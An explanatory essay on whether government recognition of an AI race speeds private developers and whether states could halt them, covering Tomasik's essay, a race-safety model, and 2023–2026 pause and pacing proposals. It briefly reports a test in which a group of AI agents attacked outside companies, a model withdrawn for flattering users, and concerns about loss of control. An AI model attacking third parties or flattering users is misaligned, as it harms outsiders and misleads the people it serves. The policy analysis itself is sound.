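# Would government recognition of an AI race speed up private developers, and could states then halt them?

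## The two claims and where they come from

In an AI race, each party gains by having powerful artificial intelligence before the others. The parties may be companies competing for customers and investors, or states seeking military or strategic advantage. Most writers call a race between states an arms race. A government officially recognises an AI race when it treats AI as a contest with rival states, whether in its statements, through funding and favourable rules, or by taking control of AI development.

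In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Brian Tomasik claimed that if governments took AI arms races seriously, private developers would speed up, but that the same governments might then be able to impose moratoria (binding halts) on private development. It is therefore unclear whether warning a government about a race would do more to start it or to stop it.

Tomasik wrote the essay for the Foundational Research Institute, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk. He gives each claim one sentence. He offers no mechanism for the speed-up and names no law under which a government could order a halt, so both claims are conjectures. The first is stronger, since he writes that recognition "would" encourage the developers but only that governments "may be able to" stop them, which leaves open whether they would choose to. The essay dates from December 2013, but Tomasik revised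 it until February 2016, so he may have written the two sentences after the first version.

### Tomasik's argument

The essay starts from the view that governments have "a decent chance" of being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Tomasik thought that the militaries of powerful countries would have to be "very naive" to let private research continue indefinitely. He expected the US armed forces to eventually seize the work from a company such as Google or Facebook, unless the military already had a secret lead. He pointed to the Manhattan Project, the Space Race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, to show what the US government can do when it tries hard.

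Tomasik also relied on *Machine intelligence, part 2*, a blog post by Sam Altman, the investor who later ran OpenAI. Altman wrote that governments, once serious about superhuman machine intelligence, "are likely to out-resource any private company". He made the remark as a bracketed aside while arguing for regulation. He wanted companies to show regulators their current capabilities from time to time, and thought that ideal rules would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". One of Tomasik's sources therefore already contained the idea that an alert government might speed up some developers and slow down others.

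Tomasik worried about a race between governments because hostile countries are more inclined to use AI as a weapon, and because a party that wants to win will skimp on safety. He was less sure that rivalry always speeds up development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that competing teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik noted that they also would not share what they learned about making it more capable, which would slow them down, and he could not tell which effect was larger.

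The two claims came out of an objection that a friend raised when Tomasik mentioned the topic. The friend said it might be better if the idea of an AI arms race did not become widely known, because governments might take it more seriously and start the race earlier. That would leave less time to prepare and to research how to make AI safe.

Tomasik's first answer was that a race between governments might not be the worst case, and could easily be preferable to a "Wild West" race among a dozen private developers, where coordination might be impossible. A comment under the version he posted to the forum LessWrong, also titled *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, argues that two states that deal with each other repeatedly may be able to agree on treaties, since each can punish the other's cheating in the next round, while a crowd of unregulated companies has far more trouble doing this.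 Tomasik concedes only after his comparison that official recognition would also encourage private developers to "step on the gas pedal", and he adds that governments which recognise the problem may be able to impose moratoria on them.

The LessWrong discussion also contains the closest thing to an argument for the second claim. One contributor reasoned that governments would prohibit private development of anything as dangerous as AGI, just as they prevent the private sale of advanced weapons. Another replied that this assumes the government sees AGI as a security threat, "which is not a given". On this view, a government would have to recognize the race before it would halt private developers.

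Tomasik's "gut feeling" was that talking openly about arms races is not too risky, and he gave five reasons:

- The basic idea is hard to contain. Governments already know of super-powerful AI, and so does anyone who goes to the cinema.
- Governments cannot work out verification measures or restrictions for a technology they do not understand.
- If they think about the problem decades before strong AI is feasible, they are more likely to cooperate and less likely to panic, because negotiations have time to work before anyone loses much ground.
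- Most analysts of military arms races do not seem to worry about publicity. Tomasik admits a selection effect here, since those who do worry would keep quiet.
- A concrete race scenario makes a better case for global governance than a vague wish for harmony.

These five points vary in quality. Tomasik himself considers the one about military analysts weak, and the one about early thinking depends on having decades, which governments in 2026 do not have. The point about verification holds up best today, since an inspector has to know what to look for. But all five concern whether governments will race one another, and none answers the remark about the gas pedal. The possible moratoria are therefore the only thing in the essay that offsets faster private development. Tomasik was not especially hopeful about restraint by states either, and went on to cite Ted Greenwood's finding that no arms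 control agreement had held back a technology that the United States both wanted and was able to develop.

### The West Point conversation

Tomasik supports his friend's worry with a footnote by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010). Chalmers was discussing an intelligence explosion, in which people build a machine more intelligent than themselves (he calls it AI+), that machine builds a better one, and so on. He considered whether "active prevention", perhaps by legal, financial and military means, might prevent this, but doubted it could succeed indefinitely.

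In a footnote to that passage, Chalmers describes a conversation with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers. They discussed whether the military or another branch of the US government might try to prevent the creation of such systems because of the risks. The consensus was that they would not, since prevention would only raise the chances that a foreign power built them first. Chalmers added that one might expect an arms race once the potential consequences were understood. On this reasoning, AI+ would carry risks for the US government whoever built it, but far greater ones if China did.

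This is weak evidence, because Chalmers does not say how many people took part and cadets do not make national policy. The reasoning is worth more than the show of hands, but the people at West Point were considering whether their government would prevent advanced AI altogether. Tomasik had in mind a narrower measure, a halt for companies. A government could order that while continuing a project of its own, and the West Point answer does not rule this out.

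Others had seen the tension before Tomasik. Carl Shulman (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, took up a possibility raised by Chalmers, that humanity would choose to restrict, slow and manage advanced AI. He weighed it against the overwhelming military advantage that a lead might bring, which would give states an incentive to race. Tomasik added private developers, who might respond to the state's interest and whom the state might also shut down.

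### What "taking the race seriously" can mean

Tomasik does not say what a government does when it takes a race seriously. It could talk about the race, fund AI development, or take it over, and there is no reason to expect companies to react the same way to each.

The easiest way for a government to recognise an AI race is to talk about it. In October 2026 President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force meant to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Such a statement does not by itself change the cost of training a model, but it could change how people justify what they were already inclined to do. A 2023 essay in Time argued that talk of an arms race strengthens the story that researchers and investors need in order to pursue their own interests.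 According to MINT Research's *AI in War and by the Military*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made the related argument in 2025 that the story of a US–China race to AGI may be self-fulfilling, because it makes cutting corners on safety seem legitimate and speeds up military adoption.

Money and favourable rules lower a company's cost of building or remove a reason for delay. When the White House unveiled an executive order and an accord with the industry in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

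It is less clear whether public shareholding would help a state halt developers. In June 2026, President Trump was exploring state investments in AI firms, according to Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026). The next month, Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government five per cent of the company. Owning shares would give a government some influence over a developer, which looks like a small step towards control, but the government would also gain when the company grew and lose money by halting it.

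Tomasik expected governments to take control of AGI eventually. A later essay, *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, makes the same prediction. It argues that once states recognise AGI as a route to power, as they did with nuclear weapons, they will want to control it and limit its spread. It also predicts that national security officials will see this before elected politicians do. A government takeover would end the private race, since no private developers would be left in it. It need not slow the work, because the same engineers might go faster with government funding.

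### Ways of holding development back

The vocabulary for restraint is loose, and people who agree on a word often want different things.

A moratorium is a binding government halt to a defined kind of AI development, either for a set time or until some condition holds. An agreement between states to forbid building superintelligence until someone can do it safely would be a conditional moratorium. Tomasik's version is a private-only moratorium, which binds companies but lets the state's own programme continue.

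Pacing means slowing the rate at which more capable models appear without stopping development. In a 2023 statement on the governance of superintelligence, OpenAI suggested one form of it, an agreed limit on how much AI capability could grow each year. As an alternative, it suggested that major governments set up a project that many existing efforts would join.

Nationalisation means that the state takes ownership of a company. According to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed in August 2026 that the United States consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if the two companies prove financially unviable in the market. Their aim was to develop AI as a public good, which has little to do with beating China and does not require anyone to stop. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues from danger instead, likening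 AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both state ownership and central management, and describes calls for them as a regular feature of every technological revolution. Nationalisation counts as a restraint only because it gives the state the power to slow development, whether or not the state would use it.

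A pause in public funding is the mildest of these measures. If DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, stopped its AI research grants for a year, university groups would be affected immediately, but a privately funded company could carry on as before.

The "AI moratorium" that the US Congress debated in 2025 would have barred individual US states from regulating AI for ten years. Unlike a halt on AI development, it would not have restricted developers. The Senate struck it from a tax bill by 99 votes to 1, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) lists Microsoft and Meta among the companies that made the moratorium their top priority.

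### What has changed since 2013

Private companies rather than governments became the frontier developers, meaning those that train the most capable AI models of their time. Tomasik had allowed for three ways in which private research might escape nationalisation: a sudden leap in capability that no one saw coming, developers who stayed underground, or developers who fled to a safe haven abroad. None of these describes 2026. The leading American companies work openly, within reach of a government that knows roughly what they are building and has so far left them in private hands. Tomasik's fallback prediction was closer. He wrote that governments would control AI development "or at least partner closely with Google", and the accord of September 2026 and the talk of public shareholdings look much more like partnership than confiscation.

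The race of governments and the Wild West of companies have also occurred together, though he treated them as alternatives. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, both limited only by financial and physical constraints.

This alters both claims. Companies that are already racing each other have less room to speed up than the developers Tomasik imagined, so the first claim depends on how much official recognition adds to the pace competition has already set. The second claim changes more. In Tomasik's picture, a private-only moratorium would have done little harm to the state's position in the race, because Google would stop while the government's own, stronger project continued. If the companies are the country's strongest developers,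 the same moratorium would stop its leading effort unless the government first took over their staff and computers. The reasoning Chalmers heard at West Point, which did not apply to the moratorium Tomasik imagined, would then apply directly to this one.

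## Would official recognition of a race speed private developers up? The arguments

Tomasik left open how recognition would speed private developers up, but later writers, most of them critics of racing, describe four ways it could. A government can pay companies to go faster, remove rules and permit requirements that slow them down, give them an argument against new restraints, or convince them that their rivals are about to speed up. It can do any of these without the others.

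### How recognition could speed developers up

Public money is the simplest way recognition could speed developers up. A government that wants to beat a rival buys AI systems for its armed forces and helps to pay for chips and data centres. This gives the company reliable income and makes investors see less risk in it, so it can train its next model earlier than its other sales would allow. Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies sought this money. In 2017, for example, Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the US acquire AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.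 AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* adds that American companies may win patronage from other governments that want a chance in the race.

Public money probably matters less to frontier developers than to defence contractors, since OpenAI raised billions without it, including $13 billion from Microsoft.

Lighter rules and faster permits help companies that have the money but must wait for permission. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", calls for removing regulatory barriers, fast-tracking AI infrastructure, discouraging US states from regulating AI and speeding up government purchases. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for officials and companies invoking national security to obtain such relief.

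How much time a company gains depends on which delay the government removes. When President Trump returned to office, he rescinded an order by President Biden that *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes as imposing basic safety reporting requirements. Writing a report hardly delays a training run, but waiting for permission to build a data centre can delay one for as long as the wait lasts. Faster permits are therefore likely to matter more than repealing reporting requirements.

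Companies can use the national-security argument against rules that do not exist yet. When a legislator proposes a safety duty, companies reply that it would help China. If the government has already declared a race with China, the legislator must argue against national policy as well as against the companies. The bill fails or comes out weaker, and the companies keep a pace they would otherwise have had to give up. The declaration prevents a slowdown rather than causing a speed-up, but development is still faster than it would have been without it.

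Companies have often used this argument. When California considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of powerful models to test them for safety before release, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to warn that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can attach the word China to anything and get it done. Recognition makes the argument stronger, but companies did not need recognition to use it. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018, well before the Action Plan.

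Finally, recognition could speed companies up by changing what they expect of each other. Once a government announces that it will support AI developers, each company has reason to think that its competitors will use the support to move faster, and that it must do the same to keep its place. Each then sees the others speeding up, which confirms the expectation. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, gives a reason to take this seriously in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, he points out, each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did so.

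The same thing can happen between countries. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, similarly argues that the proposed American Manhattan Project might set off the race it was supposed to answer, and adds that the commission that proposed it cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI for a decisive advantage.

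Even a mistaken belief in a rival's progress can speed up a programme. Most of the scientists who pushed for the American atomic bomb did so because they feared a Nazi bomb, which did not exist, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). During the "missile gap" of the 1950s, officials sidelined the Army's and Navy's doubts about Soviet missile numbers, and the United States built up its own missiles to counter a Soviet lead that did not exist. In both cases, however, it was governments and their scientists that sped up, not private companies.

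### A model of a race between developers

Tomasik relied on a short mathematical paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, for his claim that racers skimp on safety. In it, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful.

Each team has a random capability, c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so taking more precautions lowers its score, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

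A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins when e is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own safety level alone.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.3. Let enmity be 0.5, which means the follower values the leader's success half as much as its own. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can catch up only by dropping to 0.3, and its AI would then work with probability 0.3. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability 0.6, which is also worth 0.3 to the follower. The follower gains nothing by lowering its safety to catch up, so the leader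 can stay at 0.6, where the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would be tempted to overtake.

If enmity rises to 1, the leader's success is worth nothing to the follower, which will therefore give up all its remaining precautions if that lets it win. To be sure it cannot be overtaken, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the follower would have to drop to zero just to draw level. The chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent, although neither team's ability to build AI has changed. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

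A lead of 0.3 is only one that chance might produce. Averaged over all possible leads, with μ set at 1, the risk of disaster is about 42 per cent at an enmity of 0.5 and about 67 per cent at an enmity of 1. Adding teams also raises the risk, because the runner-up is then likely to be closer behind. With five teams and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is again about 67 per cent.

Surprisingly, teams in the model are always safest when they know nobody's capability, not even their own. Two teams with the maximum enmity then run a risk of 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent when both teams' capabilities are known to both. A leader that can see a rival just behind it knows that it has to take risks, while a team without that information has to settle for a middling level of caution. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on μ and e.

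Official recognition would mainly raise enmity (e). In the debate over pausing AI, Vice President Vance warned that Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and a developer who believes that will set e close to 1 for a Chinese success. But the model uses the same e for every pair of teams, while a real company's enmity can differ from rival to rival. Competition between Washington and Beijing gives an American company no added reason to mind another American company's success.

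This matters if the leader's closest rival is domestic. Suppose, extending the model a little, that an American competitor trails the leader by 0.1 at an enmity of 0.5, which is enough to lower the leader's safety level to 0.2. A Chinese competitor trailing by 0.3 would lower it only to 0.3, even at maximum enmity. More hostility towards China would therefore not change the leader's choice unless the Chinese competitor were closer.

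Recognition could also change other parts of the model, in some cases reducing the risk. The government could merge companies, leaving fewer teams, or make them keep their progress secret, so that they know less about each other. A subsidy that raises every team's capability by the same amount doesn't change the risk, because only the differences in capability matter, but subsidizing only the leader widens its lead and lets it be more careful.

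However, Tomasik's claim was about speed, and the model covers how much teams cut safety, not how long development takes. Teams in the model cannot hire more people or buy more chips, because chance fixes their capability, and when they all cut safety equally, no team's position improves. If precautions take time, skipping them brings the finish forward, and to that extent the model supports Tomasik. But a company can also speed up by spending more while testing as carefully as before, or weaken its testing while a chip shortage keeps it from speeding up.

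### Why recognition might change little

The main argument that recognition would not speed developers up is that companies are already racing each other. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the idea of a US–China race for global dominance a fiction in important respects. He writes that the race to AGI is in practice between companies, most of them American. If a company is already moving as fast as its money, chips and staff allow, a presidential speech that adds none of these cannot speed it up.

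How companies release their models offers some evidence for this. Brundage reports that by 2025 outside testing before a release had shrunk to between a few days and a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months. Better testing methods might explain part of the change, but he doubts that they explain all of it, because companies would then have fixed more of the known faults before release. He cites the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw because it flattered its users. Much of the change happened before the 2025 Action Plan, which suggests that competition for customers was enough to cause it. The timing doesn't settle the question, though, because the Biden administration was already restricting chip exports to stay ahead of China.

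China's plans also suggest that American developers have more reason to worry about rivals in San Francisco than about Chinese ones. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on getting AI into ordinary industries. Several Chinese chief executives do say they want AGI, but they have far less money than their American counterparts.

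This argument is strong against the idea that companies need a foreign rival to motivate them. It is much weaker against the idea that permits and subsidies would speed them up, because the more eager companies are, the more they will gain when the government removes an obstacle. A company that is already going as fast as its electricity supply allows, for example, will go faster if the government gets it more electricity.

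### Why state involvement might slow the work

Governments that take a technology seriously tend to want to keep it secret. Bostrom's worry that safety findings would go unshared therefore applies here too, as does Tomasik's reply that unshared capability findings would slow the race.

The field's history since then gives Tomasik some support. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. If Google had kept the design to itself, or the government had classified it, OpenAI would have had to find something similar on its own.

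But keeping a method secret does not always slow rivals by much. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and said little about the method. As Arbel and Tokson point out, the release itself showed that the approach worked. Competitors knew where to put their effort, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

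Safety research does not spread this way. Anyone who uses a model can see that it solves harder problems, but not how its developer checked it for deception, and competitors have less commercial reason to copy the checks. Secrecy would therefore probably slow the spread of safety methods more than the spread of capabilities, which supports Bostrom's argument. A government could remove this difference by keeping finished models secret too, but a company that depends on selling access to its models could not sustain that for long.

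Security vetting would also slow work, because requiring clearances would shrink the pool of researchers that laboratories could hire. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) noted that industry laboratories were competing for a limited number of talented researchers. Brundage expects procurement rules, caution and a preference for human control to delay the use of AI in national security, although he thinks competition will gradually weaken these constraints.

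Merging the companies into one project could slow development, because a merger takes time and removes the fear of losing to a domestic rival. It could also speed development up by pooling chips and staff that had been split among several companies. According to Transformer, any serious state-led effort at AGI would have to centralise computing power, and the lack of any such move by Beijing is a sign that China is not racing.

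Secrecy, vetting and mergers come with the strongest form of recognition, in which the state controls the work or supervises it closely. The United States has mostly offered money, permits and praise. A government can therefore speed companies up for years before it imposes any of the measures that would slow them down.

Two governments might still find it easier to agree than a dozen companies, as Tomasik hoped, but the negotiation would be hard. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI sits in a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian systems often look the same and an inspector would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would agree on standards to make military systems recognisable, so companies would again be part of the negotiation.

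Talking about a race can also make negotiation harder. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the American Action Plan, about a race for "global dominance", made things very difficult for people in China arguing for safety rules. But by May 2026 the American and Chinese governments were reportedly considering official discussions on AI, so a declared race does not rule out negotiation. Any agreement would slow private developers only if each government could make its own companies comply, so Tomasik's claim about moratoria is relevant here.

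### The criticism of race talk

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the risks of an actual race from those of talking about one. The dangers they listed included developers cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for researchers and China had announced its ambition to lead. They wanted researchers to find other ways of describing the technology that would encourage cooperation. Hagendorff took up their argument in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) and concluded that a race makes precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

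Others have since repeated the warning. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, in a Foreign Affairs article that the Washington think tank CNAS (2019) presented on its website, argued that the real danger to a country was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to rush unsafe systems into use, not that the country would fall behind. A collection of essays from Cambridge in June 2026 made much the same point, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Its contributors thought the accuracy of the arms-race picture mattered less than its power to bring such a race about.

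These warnings are plausible, but the support for them is weaker than their number suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper, supplied the passage about American companies racing each other, and co-wrote the research on which Transformer based its article. More importantly, although these works give good reasons to expect an effect, none of them estimates its size or measures how fast a company was moving before and after a government declared a race.

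Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, go further and argue in the legal publication Lawfare that AI development is a continuing competition in which each lead is temporary, rather than a race with a finish line like the Moon landing. Knowledge leaks through published papers, staff who change jobs, openly released models and theft. It also leaks through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. Anthropic has described distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies that involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. So when the leading American developers speed up, they tend to speed up their Chinese competitors too.

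Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last. For decades nobody has caught up with the leaders in stealth aircraft or in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to make the most advanced chips. They attribute this to factories, capital and craft knowledge, which are harder to copy than an algorithm. Their case is less secure where AI helps to build better AI, since a small lead could then grow. They doubt the returns would be large enough, because hardware and electricity would limit progress. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of AI helping to build better AI may already be visible in the work that coding agents do for AI companies. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, takes the opposite view from Arbel and Tokson and describes the contest between the United States and China as "genuinely first-past-the-post".

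Even if Arbel and Tokson are right, recognition could still affect companies. A company whose lead lasts four months has less to gain from any one sprint, but it has to keep sprinting to stay ahead. People also respond to the race they believe they are in. Arbel and Tokson themselves think that companies would balance safety against profit more carefully without race policy, which upsets this balance either by putting real pressure on them or by giving them a "convenient alibi". Only the pressure would speed a company up, because an alibi just gives it a better excuse for what it was going to do anyway.

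### What would tell the two views apart

Several observations would help to show whether recognition adds speed or only excuses:

- **What companies were waiting for.** If projects were stuck behind permits, power connections or a lack of capital, and moved once the government acted, then recognition made a difference. If they were waiting for chips or skilled staff that the government could not supply, it probably did not.
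- **Which companies sped up.** Public money should show its effect first in companies that won contracts or subsidies. If their competitors without such help sped up just as much, commercial rivalry or fear of being left behind is the better explanation.
- **What they responded to.** A company that brings forward a release after a competitor's launch is following the market. One that changes its plans after a government announcement, when no competitor has done anything new, is responding to recognition.
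- **What China did next.** If Chinese developers or their government turned towards AGI after American declarations, and gave those declarations as the reason, the warnings about a self-fulfilling race would look much better.
- **What happened to safety rules.** If bills failed after legislators changed their minds over China, the national-security argument preserved a speed that the law would otherwise have reduced. If the votes were never there, the argument was decoration.

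Dates alone will not show whether official recognition sped developers up. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and DeepSeek released R1 the same day. An American company that sped up that month might have been reacting to the government, to DeepSeek or to other American companies, which had all seen the same news.

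## Would states halt or slow private developers? The positions

People who have since discussed Tomasik's second claim disagree about whether governments could halt private developers, whether they should, and whether they would while a rival state carried on. Some want governments to stop the development of the most capable AI. Others, including the heads of the leading American companies, want it to go more slowly. A third group expects governments to leave their companies alone, or thinks they should.

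### The case for a halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. They argued that nobody, including the developers, could reliably understand or control such systems, and that unelected technology leaders had no right to take the risk on everyone's behalf. They added that society had paused dangerous technologies before, such as human cloning. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory stopped and no government imposed the moratorium.

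In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. The prohibition would have no fixed time limit and would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. This is a conditional moratorium, and its conditions are strict enough that it could last for decades. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. They did not say who would enforce the prohibition.

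The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was called the Singularity Institute when Shulman worked there, went into more detail in a draft treaty published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and bans research leading towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI. Because the two countries do not trust each other, each would track the other's AI chips and check what they were being used for.

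MIRI starts from the premise that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control. If so, it hardly matters who builds one, because any builder would lose control of it. Each country would then gain very little by being first, and would have a reason to stop as long as it could see that the other had stopped.

This reverses the reasoning that Chalmers heard at West Point. The disagreement is about how likely whoever builds superintelligence is to control it. Armstrong and colleagues' model values one's own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. Suppose a Chinese success is worth 0.2 to Washington. If the builder has a 90 per cent chance of keeping control, winning the race is worth 0.9 and losing it 0.18, so Washington has a strong reason to race. If the chance is only 5 per cent, winning is worth 0.05 and losing 0.01, and almost any halt is better than either. The model assumes that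 a team which takes every precaution is completely safe, but MIRI's researchers deny that anyone knows what those precautions would be.

Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, though advances in AI could weaken it. They conceded that the political will did not exist.

In *Trump's Anthropic Action Proves International AI Moratorium Is Possible*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2026) argues that a moratorium is politically possible, citing the export controls that the Trump administration placed on Anthropic in June 2026. An export control requires a company to get a licence before it sends listed goods or technology abroad or releases them to foreign nationals. The case is good evidence that the US government will sometimes act against a leading American developer, but weaker evidence that an international moratorium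 is possible. Restricting who may receive a model does not stop the company from training the next one, and one government's action against its own company is little evidence of whether two rival governments would restrain theirs together.

Neither nonprofit sells AI, so a halt would not cost them revenue, but both depend on donors who take the danger seriously. Elon Musk had more to gain. He signed the 2023 letter in the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI, which could have used the six-month pause to catch up.

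### The case for pacing

By 2026, some leaders of the companies building the most capable models also supported slowing down. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that "a slightly slower pace" might be good, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

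In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. They argued that society may therefore need the option to buy time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. They formally asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

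The signatories asked only for the means to slow down if it becomes necessary, not for anyone to slow down now. That is a modest request, which may explain why so many senior people could sign, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to Willison (2026), the list had grown to 1,324 signatories by the start of August. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies.

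Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company would rather that all of them slowed down than that all of them raced. But a company gains by racing if the others slow down, and falls behind by slowing down if the others race. Each therefore races whatever the others do, and they end up with a result that none of them wanted. A law can change this by penalizing companies that race. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment under the employees' statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

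Amodei set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and gave two reasons for having become more cautious. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July, during a test, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei thought a similar group of more capable agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

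His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access to its work that an employee has, as banks sometimes do with their supervisors. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

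He insisted that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show such behaviour, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

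The other companies responded quickly. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday in September.

### Amodei's proposed law

On 30 November Amodei turned his plan into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

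1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models for risks to do with biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a model's release and also its training or use inside the company, provided that it followed a well-defined procedure.
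3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). This would limit how much each model contributes to its successor. If a company finished a new model every 120 days, a 90-day wait would leave only 30 days to use each model to develop the next. The wait would delay each new model by less than the full 60 to 90 days, because engineers could keep working with older models.

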